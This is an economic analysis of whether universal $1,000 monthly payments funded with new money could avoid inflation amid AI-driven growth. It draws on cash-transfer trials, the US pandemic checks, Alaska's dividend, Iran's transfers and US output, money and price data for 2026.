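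A drop of 5 to 6 percent in hours is far from a mass withdrawal from work, and people benefit from the extra leisure. But working less would make Musk's condition on output harder to meet while the economy still depends on human labor. If everyone responded the same way, $3.12 trillion in annual payments would reduce earned income by about $900 billion. An equal drop in output would be a decline of about 2.8 percent. If new money funded the payments and velocity stayed constant, prices would then rise by about 13 percent in the first year, compared with 9.9 percent in the earlier example. This is a rough extrapolation from young, mostly poor adults. Richer people might respond differently, and one study of lottery winners found larger reductions in work.

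The trial also tests the idea that the payments would not raise prices because people would save them. Participants used nearly all of the money each month, either to buy more or to make up for lower earnings. Most of the extra spending went to everyday goods and services. Recipients with higher incomes would probably save more, but a government could not count on low-income households to do the same.

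Other American trials have generally found smaller effects on work, as Vivalt and colleagues describe.

| Program | Payment | Recipients | Comparison group | Effect on work or earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Eats | $400 a month for 9 months | 1,067 | 730 | No significant change in employment or hours |
| Baby's First Years | $333 a month for 6 years | 400 mothers | 600 mothers, $20 a month | No effect found on mothers' employment |
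| Compton Pledge | About $450 a month for 2 years | 695 households | 1,402 households | Moderate fall in other income |
| One-time payments, 2020–21 | $2,000 or $500 | 2,073 | 3,170 | Slightly lower earnings, no effect on employment |

All of these programs paid each person less in total than the $36,000 that each OpenResearch recipient received. That may be why the effects were smaller, although the programs also served different people, and two of them ran during the worst of the pandemic. Many other cities have tried similar payments. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) reviewed the American pilots using a Stanford University list that includes any regular, unconditional cash program, with or without a randomized comparison group.

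### Cash for workers displaced by AI

In March 2026, the AI Dividend program began paying $1,000 a month for a year to people who had lost work or pay to AI. It started with 25 to 50 recipients and $300,000, according to an article quoted in BIEN's *The term "basic Income" in this article* (2026). That would cover 25 people for the full year. The organizers hoped to distribute $3 million in 2026, partly by persuading AI companies to contribute. BIEN, an international network of basic income researchers and advocates, objected to the label "basic income", which does not fit payments limited to affected workers.

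The program is unlikely to show much about how cash payments affect work. AI Coachella Valley's *First AI-Specific Cash Assistance Program Launches as UBI Debate Accelerates* (2026) reported that the organizers choose recipients on a rolling basis, and mentioned no comparison group. Without one, researchers can't tell whether someone who finds a new job after six months would have found it without the payments. Even a randomized trial would have to decide who counts as displaced by AI. Gizmodo's *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers* noted that when the game company Epic Games laid off more than 1,000 people, it explicitly said that it was not replacing them with AI.

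Pilot programs in the San Francisco Bay Area have paid recipients about $1,300 a month for a year. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) discussed them as a possible response to AI and quoted a reporter who had followed recipients and seen them buy "little things" that mattered a lot to them. These accounts help explain what the money means to people but do not measure its effect on employment.

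Far more money is going into training. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reported that a new nonprofit, RAISE US, had over $500 million for education and training programs with states and large employers, more than 1,600 times what the AI Dividend started with. A trial that randomly offered displaced workers either cash or training of equal cost would be valuable, but none appears to have reported results.

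### What a local trial cannot measure

A trial measures a payment's effect by subtracting the comparison group's results from the recipients'. If a national program raised all prices by 10 percent, both groups would pay the higher prices, and the subtraction would show no inflation. Local trials can also miss some inflation, because shoppers and goods move between villages. In their Kenyan model, Walker and colleagues find that comparisons based on how much money arrived nearby miss 40 to 65 percent of the inflation. If true inflation was 1.3 percent, such comparisons would detect only about 0.5 to 0.8 percent. That range is still well above the measured average of 0.1 percent, so the model and the market data do not fully agree.

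The OpenResearch payments were far too small to affect national prices. They cost $12 million a year for the main group, while $1,000 a month for every adult citizen would cost 260,000 times as much. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) makes the general point that a broad cash subsidy can also affect people through job, commodity and financial markets.

The funding differs too. Donors outside the area paid for the Kenyan transfers, which came to less than 0.1 percent of national output. Kenya's central bank had no reason to respond, and nobody expected higher taxes to follow. To learn how a central bank and a whole country react, economists have to study payments made to entire populations, such as those during the pandemic.

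A permanent income might also change behavior more than a temporary one. OpenResearch participants knew when their payments would end, and the organizers reminded them during the last year. Leaving a career for a three-year payment would have been risky. A payment of $1,000 a month adds up to $600,000 over 50 years, nearly 17 times what each participant received. People who plan far ahead might cut back on work much more, or retire earlier. Most participants seem to have spent each month's money as it arrived, and people who do the same with a permanent income might behave much as participants did in the trial.

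None of these trials took place in an economy where machines do most of the work. The OpenResearch participants could still look for ordinary jobs, and 58 percent were employed at the start. If AI already did those jobs, people would have less paid work to give up, and working less would reduce economic output only a little. But the payment would have to replace wages instead of adding to them. A single $1,000 check would cover just over half of the monthly mortgage payment for the household in the earlier example with a $300,000 mortgage.

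## What national cash payments did to inflation

When a government pays everyone at once, there is no unpaid group to compare them with, so economists must estimate how prices would have changed without the money. Their estimates differ widely even for the best-documented case, the checks that the US government sent to most Americans in 2020 and 2021. Alaska and Iran have paid whole populations for longer, with very different results for prices.

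### The pandemic checks

Congress approved three rounds of checks. *Three rounds of stimulus checks* (2022), a tally on the federal government's pandemic oversight site, gives the amounts below. The Peterson Foundation, which campaigns for lower deficits, lists the cost of the first two rounds. The Tax Foundation cites an official estimate of about $867 billion for all three. Subtracting the first two rounds from that total leaves roughly $411 billion for the third.

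| Approved | Per adult | Per child | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | $1,200 | $500 | $292 billion |
| December 2020 | $600 | $600 | $164 billion |
| March 2021 | $1,400 | $1,400 | $411 billion |

A couple with two young children could receive $11,400 in about a year. A single adult could receive $3,200, slightly more than three months of payments at $1,000 a month. The checks shrank for single people earning over $75,000 and couples earning over $150,000, so the richest households got nothing.

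By the end of 2021, the government had sent out 476 million payments worth $814 billion, or just under 4 percent of a year's GDP. The GAO's *Stimulus Checks* gives a higher total of $931 billion, which seems to include monthly advances of a tax credit for parents.

The government borrowed the money for the checks (Rugaber and Wiseman, 2025, *Users on Musk's X want to use DOGE savings to send $5,000*). But the Fed bought more than $3 trillion of Treasury securities over the same period, so new money indirectly funded much of the deficit. M2 grew 40 percent, from about $15.4 trillion in February 2020 to about $21.5 trillion at the end of 2021. The checks equaled about 13 percent of that increase.

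Real output grew by about 4 percent over those two years. With constant velocity, prices would have risen by about 35 percent. Consumer prices were actually about 8 percent higher by the end of 2021 and 19 percent higher by the end of 2023, because velocity collapsed and then recovered slowly. Prices rose, as Musk's rule predicts, but the rule would have been a poor guide to how much or when.

### Comparing the United States with other countries

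US inflation peaked at about 9 percent in June 2022. Supply chains had broken down worldwide, so comparing the United States with countries that faced the same disruption but spent less is one way to isolate the effect of US policy. *Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?* (Jordà, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compares the United States with nine other rich economies, including Canada, Germany and Britain, using household income after taxes and benefits, adjusted for inflation, to measure support. US incomes jumped twice, after the relief laws of March 2020 and March 2021, while incomes elsewhere rose only moderately. During 2021, core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, rose from below 2 percent to above 4 percent in the United States and from around 1 percent to 2.5 percent in the other countries.

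They then estimated a Phillips curve, an equation that relates inflation to past inflation, expected inflation and the strength of demand. They used it to simulate a United States that had supported incomes only as much as the less generous countries did. In that simulation, inflation in the fourth quarter of 2021 was about 3 percentage points lower than it actually was.

Jordà and his coauthors, who worked at the San Francisco Fed, stressed that the estimate was very uncertain because there was so little data from the pandemic. It was also at the upper end of the estimates available at the time. They added that without the spending, the economy might have fallen into deflation, which would have been harder to manage.

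### Where shortages come from

In *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?*, Bernanke and Blanchard (2023) estimated how much energy prices, food prices, shortages and the number of job vacancies per unemployed worker each contributed to US inflation. They treated these as outside influences in a model with four equations, for wages, prices, and short-run and long-run inflation expectations. They measured shortages by how often people searched for the word on Google. They then simulated inflation with and without the pandemic-era changes in each influence.

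Shortages were the largest source of inflation in the second quarter of 2021. Energy prices accounted for much of the rise from late 2021 to mid-2022 and much of the fall afterward. The tight job market contributed little at first, but its contribution was growing by early 2023. Without these shocks, inflation would probably have stayed at about 2 percent or slightly higher.

This breakdown does not rule out the checks as a cause of inflation, because the model has no separate category for government spending. Suppose families use their checks to buy cars while factories lack computer chips. Dealers run out, people search for news of the shortage, and the model counts the higher prices under shortages even though extra demand helped cause them. Bernanke and Blanchard likewise wrote in their conclusion that inflation largely reflected strong demand, which they attributed to easy fiscal and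 monetary policy, savings built up during the pandemic, and reopening.

Lorenzoni (2025), in *What Caused U.S. Postpandemic Inflation?*, tried to measure the hidden part of the fiscal effect by adding an equation in which fiscal policy affects shortages. He estimates that fiscal policy added a total of 2.4 percentage points to inflation between early 2020 and early 2025. His version attributes to fiscal policy much of the inflation that the original model attributes to shortages. He still treats energy prices as an outside influence, so his estimate excludes any effect of US demand on oil prices. He also found that the original model's estimated responses to individual shocks were generally too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

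### Transfers as surprises

A third method is to isolate changes in government payments that the economy's usual behavior cannot explain. In *Are Fiscal Transfers Inflationary?*, Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Shin (2026) used quarterly US data since 1953. Benefits normally rise in a recession because more people claim them, so the researchers assumed that transfers respond only to output growth within a quarter. They counted any further rise as a policy surprise and estimated how prices and output reacted.

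In this model, the surprise transfers had raised the price level by about 5 percent by the end of 2021. Spread evenly over 2020 and 2021, that is about 2.5 percent a year, close to the estimate by Jordà and colleagues. Supply shocks, especially broken supply chains, raised prices more. Without the transfers, real output per person in the same model would have fallen by more than 20 percent, a collapse comparable to the Great Depression.

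These results require a large extrapolation from the historical data, because some of the pandemic surprises were about 50 times the typical size. A typical surprise raises prices by just under 0.2 percent after five years. The results also depend on letting the economy's behavior change over time. When Arias and colleagues used a simpler model with fixed relationships, demand as a whole raised prices substantially. In their main model, the other demand forces more than offset the effect of the transfers.

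### Why the estimates disagree

| Study | What it measures | Period | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordà and colleagues | Support for household incomes | To late 2021 | About 3 points of annual core inflation |
| Arias and colleagues | Surprise transfers to people | To late 2021 | Price level about 5% higher |
| Lorenzoni | Fiscal policy acting through shortages | Early 2020 to early 2025 | 2.4 points in total |

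The estimates differ partly because they measure different things: an annual inflation rate, a price level or a five-year total. The remaining disagreement depends mainly on how each study treats supply limits. When demand rises beyond what supply can meet, economists can reasonably attribute the higher prices to either the demand or the supply limit. *Quantifying the Inflationary Impact of Fiscal Stimulus under Supply Constraints* (di Giovanni, Kalemli-Özcan and colleagues, 2023) includes those limits in a model of the period from December 2019 to June 2022. In that model, demand explained about two-thirds of inflation, and fiscal stimulus explained at least half of that portion, or about a third or more of the total.

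Dynan and Elmendorf, in *Fiscal policy and the pandemic-era surge in US inflation*, put still more weight on the stimulus, arguing that it pushed demand beyond what the economy could produce and that supply shocks after the initial impact of COVID-19 played a smaller role. By contrast, *Does Unconventional Monetary and Fiscal Policy Contribute to the COVID Inflation Surge* (2024), a Bank of Canada working paper, used several methods and found that these policies had no overall effect on US inflation. It attributes this to the policies also supporting supply, which offset the pressure from demand.

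Financial market data can be used to check how stimulus affects inflation without a model of supply chains. Two Senate elections in Georgia on January 5, 2021, decided whether Democrats would control the chamber and could pass a large stimulus. Hazell and Hobler (2024), whose work Lorenzoni summarizes, studied how investors' inflation forecasts changed with the result. A 50-percentage-point rise in the chance of a Democratic win raised the expected price level a year later by 0.65 percent. Investors evidently thought the stimulus would be inflationary, but they expected far less inflation than followed.

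### How much was due to the checks alone

None of these estimates covers only the checks. The three relief laws together cost about $5 trillion and also paid for unemployment benefits, aid to businesses and other programs. The type of spending seems to have mattered. *Inflationary Effects of Fiscal Support to Households and Firms*, a study of 10 large economies, found that support for consumers raised inflation and support for companies did not. The effect appeared five weeks after an announcement and peaked at 12 weeks. It was larger when consumer confidence was rising.

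The stimulus checks made up about 16 percent of the $5 trillion in pandemic relief. If they contributed proportionally to the 3 percentage points of inflation that Jordà and colleagues found, they added about half a point. That estimate is probably too low, because much of the remaining money went to businesses or other uses that did less to raise household spending.

The second calculation uses an estimate that the economist Jason Furman, a former adviser to President Obama, gave in the Washington Examiner's *Downside of $2,000 tariff dividend checks*. He said $2,000 checks would raise prices by about one percentage point over a couple of years. Such checks would cost at least $300 billion, so the same ratio gives about 2.7 points for $814 billion. That is probably too high, because Furman was considering an economy near full employment, whereas unemployment was close to 15 percent when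 the first checks went out.

By the end of 2023, U.S. consumer prices were about 11 percentage points higher than they would have been with steady inflation of 2 percent. On either calculation of the checks' effect, most of that increase had other causes. Inflation in Britain and the euro area passed 10 percent in 2022 without comparable checks, largely because Russia's invasion of Ukraine made energy expensive there.

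Older payments to veterans provide clearer evidence of the effects of checks because the government did not send them to fight a recession. In January 1950, a date determined by paperwork, it returned surplus life insurance premiums to veterans of the Second World War. The payments totaled more than 4 percent of a quarter's GDP, and the average recipient got about $2,500 in today's money. *The Macroeconomic Effect of Stimulus Checks* (Guerreiro, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) reports that retail sales were about 12 percent higher by June.

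The study combined this payment with other one-off payments to veterans and Social Security recipients. On average, consumer spending was about 1 percent higher a year later, while consumer prices rose by about 0.5 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. This is reassuring about ordinary one-off checks but less so about large ones, because the method gives every payment equal weight and many were below 0.1 percent of a quarter's GDP.

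### Alaska's annual dividend

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents, including children, a dividend every year since 1982. The money comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which the state built from oil revenue and invests in shares, bonds and property. The dividend has usually been $1,000 to $2,000. In 2019 it was $1,606 per person, or about $1 billion in total, roughly 2 percent of the state's GDP.

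The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested whether the dividend made people work less. They compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states, chosen to match Alaska before the payments began. They found no effect on the share of people employed, although the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less while the extra spending created jobs for others, particularly in businesses that serve local customers. The OpenResearch trial was too small to create such jobs.

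Price data show no obvious inflation from Alaska's dividend. By 2019, consumer prices in Anchorage, the state's largest city, were about 2.3 times their 1982–84 average, compared with about 2.6 times nationally. An oil bust in the mid-1980s pushed down local rents and house prices, so this comparison cannot prove that the dividend was harmless. Alaska also buys most of its goods from elsewhere, and its residents hardly influence the prices of those goods. A nationwide program would lack that advantage.

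### Iran's transfers from 2010

In December 2010, Iran's government cut its huge subsidies for energy and bread and began paying people cash instead. The price of rationed gasoline quadrupled. Nearly the whole population registered for the payments, and each registered person, rich or poor, adult or child, received 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45. The payments came to more than a quarter of a typical household's income and cost the country roughly 6 to 7 percent of GDP a year.

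Replacing a subsidy with cash need not add to total demand. If a family's energy bills rise by $100 a month and it receives $100, it can buy about what it bought before. If it receives $130, the extra $30 needs another source of funding. Iran's transfers cost more than the higher energy prices brought in, and the government covered part of the gap by borrowing from the central bank.

Official inflation was 12.4 percent in the Iranian year that ended in March 2011. It rose to 21.5, 30.5 and 34.7 percent in the next three years. The payment stayed at 455,000 rials, and by the last year it bought less than half as much as it had at the start.

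At least four things pushed prices up. Higher energy prices raised the cost of living directly and made transport and manufacturing more expensive. The transfers put more money into circulation than the reform had collected. The central bank was also financing a large public housing program. In 2012, US and European sanctions cut Iran's oil exports roughly in half, and the rial lost more than half its value on the open market, which made imports far more expensive.

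The timing suggests that the transfers were not the main cause of the worst inflation. Inflation fell to 15.6 percent in the year to March 2015, after some sanctions had eased and the currency had steadied, even though the monthly payments continued. But by then rising prices had reduced what the payments could buy, so they were adding less to demand.

The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei compared households that began receiving the transfers at different times and found no evidence that the money reduced the labor supply.

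### Which conditions mattered

The cases differ in where the money came from, how large the payments were and whether people expected more of them.

| Case | Yearly size | Main source of funds | Expected to recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| US checks, 2020–21 | Just under 4% of GDP | Borrowing, alongside large Fed bond purchases | No |
| US veterans, 1950 | About 1% of GDP | Insurance surplus, paid out through federal borrowing | Not at this size |
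| Alaska | About 2% of state GDP | Investment income | Yes |
| Iran | 6–7% of GDP | Higher energy prices and central bank credit | Yes |

Payments of $1,000 a month would be larger than any of these, at nearly 10 percent of GDP every year. Even the one-off $5,000 checks that Trump promised in 2026 would cost about $1.3 trillion, according to Axios' *The macroeconomics of $5K checks* (2026), more than all three pandemic rounds combined.

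Alaska's payments continue each year without new money because the fund earns the income before paying it out. When a government borrows to fund payments, it remains unclear who will eventually bear the cost. Lorenzoni also describes Barro and Bianchi (2023), who argue that inflation paid for about half of the extra pandemic spending in a sample of rich countries by reducing the real value of government debt, at bondholders' expense.

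Spare capacity helps explain why the same kind of check can have different effects. In spring 2020, many workers were idle and spending had collapsed. The third round of checks arrived a year later, when the economy was already reopening. The Washington Examiner's *Downside* article quoted Furman as saying that when the economy is close to full employment, people spend more but "won't really be able to buy much more".

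The size of the payment affects inflation in two opposing ways. Households tend to spend a smaller share of a large windfall than of a small one. The Minneapolis Fed's *When measuring the effect of large fiscal transfers there are no shortcuts* reports that ignoring this overstates the economic effect of a stimulus worth 2 percent of GDP by 34 percent. But large payments use up spare capacity sooner.

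Recurring payments give people a reason to spend more freely, since they don't have to save this month's check for next year. Central banks may also respond more strongly. Arias and colleagues cite research on Social Security showing that US policymakers often saw benefit increases as a reason to tighten monetary policy.

Arias and colleagues tested how much the Fed's response matters by simulating pandemic-sized transfers during the recession that began in late 2007. In the simulation, prices rose much less than they did after 2020, because the Fed's behavior in the earlier period implied a faster and larger rise in interest rates. In *Fiscal shocks, inflation and the Lucas Critique*, Sumner argues that the Fed has learned from 2021 and would now be far more likely to offset a similar stimulus. If he is right, a new round of checks would cause less inflation than the pandemic estimates imply.

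### Payments during very fast growth

None of these payments coincided with a lasting boom in what an economy could produce. The closest case was 2021, when US real output grew by about 6 percent, roughly twice its long-run average, but inflation still surged. Much of that growth came from businesses reopening and rehiring workers after the slump, and spending recovered faster than supply. For payments to be safe, capacity has to grow at least as fast as the spending they add, which a high growth rate alone does not guarantee.

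A year of $1,000 monthly payments would cost $3.12 trillion, about ten times as much as the $2,000 checks, so Furman's rule of thumb implies that prices would rise by about 10 percent. The equation of exchange gave 9.9 percent for the first year. The estimates are close partly by luck, since one method starts from spending and the other from money, and Furman's figure is only a guess for a much smaller program.

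Rapid growth from AI could reduce the inflation, but the pandemic shows why that growth would need to be broad. A chip shortage was enough to make cars scarce, and shortages in a few industries raised the overall price level because prices elsewhere did not fall to compensate.

During the pandemic, support for consumers affected prices within about three months of its announcement. Large payments sent in expectation of an AI boom could therefore raise prices well before the boom arrived.

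## US output, money and prices in 2026

The US economy grew quickly in the third quarter of 2026, partly because companies were spending heavily on AI. But the money supply was growing faster than output, and prices were rising by almost 4 percent a year, so the economy did not meet Musk's condition.

| Measure | Latest figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | Up 4.3% (annual rate) | Third quarter of 2026 |
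| Output per hour, nonfarm businesses | Up 2.1% | Year to the third quarter |
| M2 | Up 5.9% | Year to October |
| Consumer price index (CPI) | Up 3.7% | Year to September |
| PCE price index | Up 3.8% | Year to October |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 4.92% | September 10 |

Brown (2026) reported the GDP figure in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. It replaced a first estimate of 3.4 percent. The personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index is the Fed's preferred measure of consumer prices. The better-known CPI has no 12-month rate for October because a government shutdown stopped officials from collecting prices in October 2025, as Cameron explained in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* (2026). The Treasury yield reported by Axios was close to a 19-year high.

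### Output compared with money

US output rose by 1.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026). That is an annual rate of 4.3 percent, the growth the economy would have if it kept up this pace for a whole year. The annual rate was much lower in the previous three quarters, with 0.2 percent at the end of 2025, 2.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026*, 2026) and 2.2 percent in the second. Over all four quarters, output grew by about 2.2 percent, less than its long-run average of 3.1 percent.

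In the Federal Reserve's figures, average M2 was 5.6 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, so money grew about two and a half times as fast as output. In the third quarter alone, M2 grew at an annual rate of 6.6 percent.

Musk told Nikhil Kamath in November 2025 that the money supply could not keep up with output in the future. Money growth has sped up since then. The 12-month growth rate of M2 was 4.6 percent in February 2026 and 5.6 percent in June, according to FRED's *M2* (2026). By September it was 5.7 percent, the fastest since May 2022 according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US Money Supply Is Growing at Its Fastest Pace Since May 2022* (2026), and in October it was 5.9 percent.

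The second quarter shows how the equation of exchange works with real figures. In its August estimate, the Bureau of Economic Analysis found that GDP at current prices had grown at an annual rate of 8.0 percent, while real GDP had grown by only 1.5 percent. M2 grew at a rate of 7.4 percent. Velocity must therefore have risen by about 0.6 percent and the price of the average product by 6.4 percent:

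1.074 × 1.006 ≈ 1.064 × 1.015

The bureau has since raised its estimate of real growth to 2.2 percent, which would put the price increase at about 5.7 percent if the current-price figure stayed the same. Under either estimate, higher prices account for most of the increase in spending. The quarter was unusual because energy had become much more expensive that spring.

Under Musk's own rule, the US cannot currently fund payments with new money without raising prices. If output grows by 2.2 percent a year and velocity stays constant, M2 can grow by about $518 billion a year without raising prices. It grew by $1.31 trillion in the year to October, without any such payments. If the payments were the only source of new money, $518 billion would give each adult citizen about $166 a month, but the Fed would first have to stop banks from adding to the money supply through lending.

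### How much of the inflation comes from oil

Consumer prices rose 22.0 percent in the five years to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026*. That is about 4.1 percent a year, roughly twice the Fed's goal. The bureau reported that inflation had fallen to 2.4 percent by January 2026, but energy prices then jumped 10.9 percent in March. By May, inflation was 4.2 percent, and energy accounted for more than 60 percent of that month's price increase, according to the bureau. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, attributed the higher energy prices to the fighting with Iran.

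Gasoline cost 37.4 percent more in October than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). Given gasoline's weight in the index, that increase adds about 1.1 percentage points to annual inflation. AI has little to do with the price of gasoline, so a fair test of Musk's forecast should exclude that contribution.

The CPI excluding food and energy rose by 2.4 percent in the year to August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported. It rose by 0.3 percent in each month from August to October, a pace equal to 3.7 percent a year. The PCE index excluding food and energy rose by 3.3 percent in the year to October, compared with 3.1 percent in the year to September. If oil became cheap again, inflation would probably fall to between 2 and 3.5 percent.

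The CPI fell in one month of 2026, dropping by 0.4 percent in June, when energy prices fell by 5.7 percent. It began rising again in July.

Tariffs are harder to separate from AI, because both can make imported electronics more expensive. Tariffs have been raising about $300 billion a year, according to Axios, or roughly 1 percent of GDP. If importers passed all of it on to customers, prices would be about 1 percent higher, but they would not keep rising unless the tariffs did. Goods other than food and energy, which include most imported consumer products, became only 0.6 percent more expensive between March and October. Tariffs have therefore probably added little to inflation since the spring, unless these goods would otherwise have become cheaper.

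### How AI is raising prices

Data centers use up chips, copper, electricity and construction work well before they add to output. Wiseman reported that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter. Business investment as a whole grew by 12.7 percent, its fastest pace since 2020 (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*).

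Demand has been growing faster than domestic production. Consumer spending and private investment in buildings, equipment and software together grew at an annual rate of 5.8 percent in the third quarter, compared with 4.3 percent for GDP. Imports filled part of the gap, and Rainey noted a surge in purchases of foreign chips. Importing chips eases the pressure on American factories, but it does not help much when there is demand for the same chips from data centers all over the world.

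Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter, its sixth decline in seven quarters. Rainey wrote that data centers had displaced home building, while Wiseman blamed high mortgage rates. Both could be right, since data center developers compete with home builders for electricians and borrowed money. Building fewer homes would eventually raise rents, and housing costs make up 35 percent of the CPI.

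So far, AI has had a small direct effect on the prices households pay. The table shows how much several items added to the 1.4 percent rise in consumer prices between July and October 2026, calculated from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly figures.

| Item | Share of the index | Price change | Effect on overall prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gasoline | 4.1% | +14.5% | +0.5 points |
| Housing costs | 35.2% | +1.0% | +0.4 points |
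| Electricity | 2.5% | +0.9% | +0.02 points |
| Computers and home devices | 0.3% | +5.8% | +0.02 points |
| Software | 0.03% | −3.3% | −0.001 points |

Computer prices rose 5.8 percent in three months, although for decades computers have tended to get cheaper for the same performance. Computers make up less than 2 percent of household spending on goods other than food and energy, but they account for about a sixth of the rise in the prices of those goods. Smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record, according to Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*. The increase was 1.4 percent, slightly more than enough to reverse the combined fall in August and September.

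Electricity prices rose 2.7 percent from March to October, while the price of gas piped to homes fell 1.6 percent, so the increase does not appear to be simply a result of higher gas prices. New demand from data centers is a plausible cause, but so are grid repairs and hot weather, and national price data cannot separate their effects.

The table leaves out indirect effects. A hospital that pays more for computers may raise its fees, and a builder who loses electricians to a data center has to offer higher wages. These effects could easily exceed the few hundredths of a point that come directly from electronics and power.

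### Where AI may be lowering prices

Software is the clearest place to look for the falling prices that Musk predicts. When the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of third-quarter growth, much of the upward revision to investment came from software. IANS reported that this was mainly because of new data on producer prices, which the bureau uses to adjust software spending for inflation. This implies that software prices were lower than the bureau first assumed.

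Suppose a company spent $100 on software last year and spends $105 this year. If prices have not changed, its real investment has grown by 5 percent. If prices have fallen by 3 percent, the same $105 represents real growth of 8.2 percent. In the equation of exchange, the price level (P) falls and real output (Y) rises while total spending (M × V) stays the same. Musk expects this to happen across the whole economy.

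It is not clear how much of the decline in software prices comes from AI, since software companies also cut prices to win customers or clear old products. Software is also such a small part of household budgets that its price would have to fall about 33 percent to lower the CPI by 0.01 percentage point. Businesses buy far more software than households do, so most of the benefit would reach households only as businesses passed on their savings.

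Prices for services that AI could replace provide even weaker evidence. Fees for tax preparation and other accounting work fell by 2.8 percent between July and October. AI can do some of this work, but the index uses a small sample and isn't seasonally adjusted, and few people need a tax preparer in the fall. The bureau did not publish a price change for legal services, another field where cheap AI advice might lower fees. Like GDP, the CPI can miss what people gain from free AI services.

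### The debate at the Federal Reserve

Before he became Fed chair, Kevin Warsh argued that AI could be a powerful disinflationary force, according to *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet* (Schmedders, 2026). He reasoned that AI would make workers more productive, so the economy could grow faster without adding to inflation and the Fed might be able to cut interest rates. His forecast is more modest than Musk's prediction of deflation.

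The argument depends on unit labor costs, the amount a business pays its workers per unit of output. If pay rises by 4 percent and output per hour by 2 percent, these costs rise by about 2 percent. If output per hour also rises by 4 percent, they stay level, and the business can give raises without charging more.

The 2025 figures only briefly seemed to support this. In the third quarter, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent and unit labor costs fell by 1.9 percent, their second decline in a row, according to Treasury & Risk's *US productivity accelerates to fastest pace in two years* (2026). In the fourth quarter, pay rose at an annual rate of 6.3 percent but output per hour by only 1.8 percent, so unit labor costs rose by 4.4 percent (Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*). Over the four quarters of 2025, unit labor costs rose by 2.4 percent. That moderate increase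 suggests that wages were not the main source of inflation, but it is not evidence of an AI breakthrough.

There has been no lasting acceleration since. The latest annual gain in output per hour was 2.1 percent, close to the 2.2 percent average that the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated in early 2026 for the current business cycle. AI could still raise productivity later, because companies often need years to reorganize their work around a new technology.

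Many of Warsh's colleagues are more worried about the present. Rugaber reported in November that several Fed policymakers thought AI was adding to inflation by raising demand for chips, electronic components, electricity and copper. The columnist Jonathan Levin, in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* (2026), called Warsh's view a long-run bet and wrote that AI was "clearly adding to inflation at the moment". The two sides can both be right about AI and still disagree about interest rates, because the Fed has to set rates before it knows when the productivity gains will come.

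The Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said in November that if AI permanently raised productivity growth, companies would want to invest more and would compete for loans, which could push interest rates up even if inflation fell. His argument counts against both the case for lower rates and Musk's suggestion that rates might go to zero.

The Fed has so far acted in line with the concern about inflation. Cameron reported that it raised its rate in September 2026 and left it unchanged in late October. After the October price data came out, many members of the rate-setting committee signaled support for further increases, possibly as early as December.

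Warsh's tone has also become more cautious. In October, he said that AI would eventually create wealth but that the path could be "very bumpy", and he promised to contain inflation, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). In a November 16 speech in San Francisco, he said AI could "supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above its long-run average. He did not mention inflation and spent more time on the risks than in earlier speeches.

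The Fed's staff is studying several scenarios for AI. EconoTimes' *Warsh Says AI Could Lift U.S. Growth but Warns of Economic Risks* (2026) describes a favorable one in which productivity rises and nearly everyone who wants a job still has one. Warsh also described a bad outcome in which AI investments earn less than expected, share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises. Prices could fall then too, which would strengthen the case for payments made with new money.

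The US economy showed little sign of such a slump in September 2026. Michael Strain, an economist at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, told Axios that it had "an existing inflation problem" and little slack. He was criticizing Trump's promise of $5,000 checks, but the same objection would apply to any large Treasury payment made now.

### What deflation by 2028 would require

In November 2025, Musk predicted deflation within about three years, so roughly two years remain. Inflation was about 3 percent when he made the prediction and has since risen, though higher oil prices explain much of the increase.

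If M2 keeps growing by 5.9 percent a year and velocity stays constant, prices will fall only if output grows faster than 5.9 percent. If total hours worked grow by half a percent a year, output per hour would have to rise by about 5.4 percent a year, more than two and a half times the present pace. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' revised figures, but growth was that fast for only one quarter.

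With monthly payments of $1,000 on top of existing money growth, output would have to grow by about 19 percent in the first year to keep prices from rising. Of the AI scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, only the extreme one would produce deflation at the current rate of money growth, and even in that scenario output growth would fall short of the 19 percent needed in the first year of payments.

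Forecasters have recently underestimated both growth and inflation. Economists surveyed by the data firm FactSet expected GDP to grow at an annual rate of 3 percent in the third quarter, and the latest estimate is 4.3 percent. That 1.3-point miss is large for a single quarter, but the gap between last year's output growth and the growth needed for deflation is almost three times as large. In October, analysts expected the CPI to rise by 0.3 percent, and it rose by 0.4 percent.

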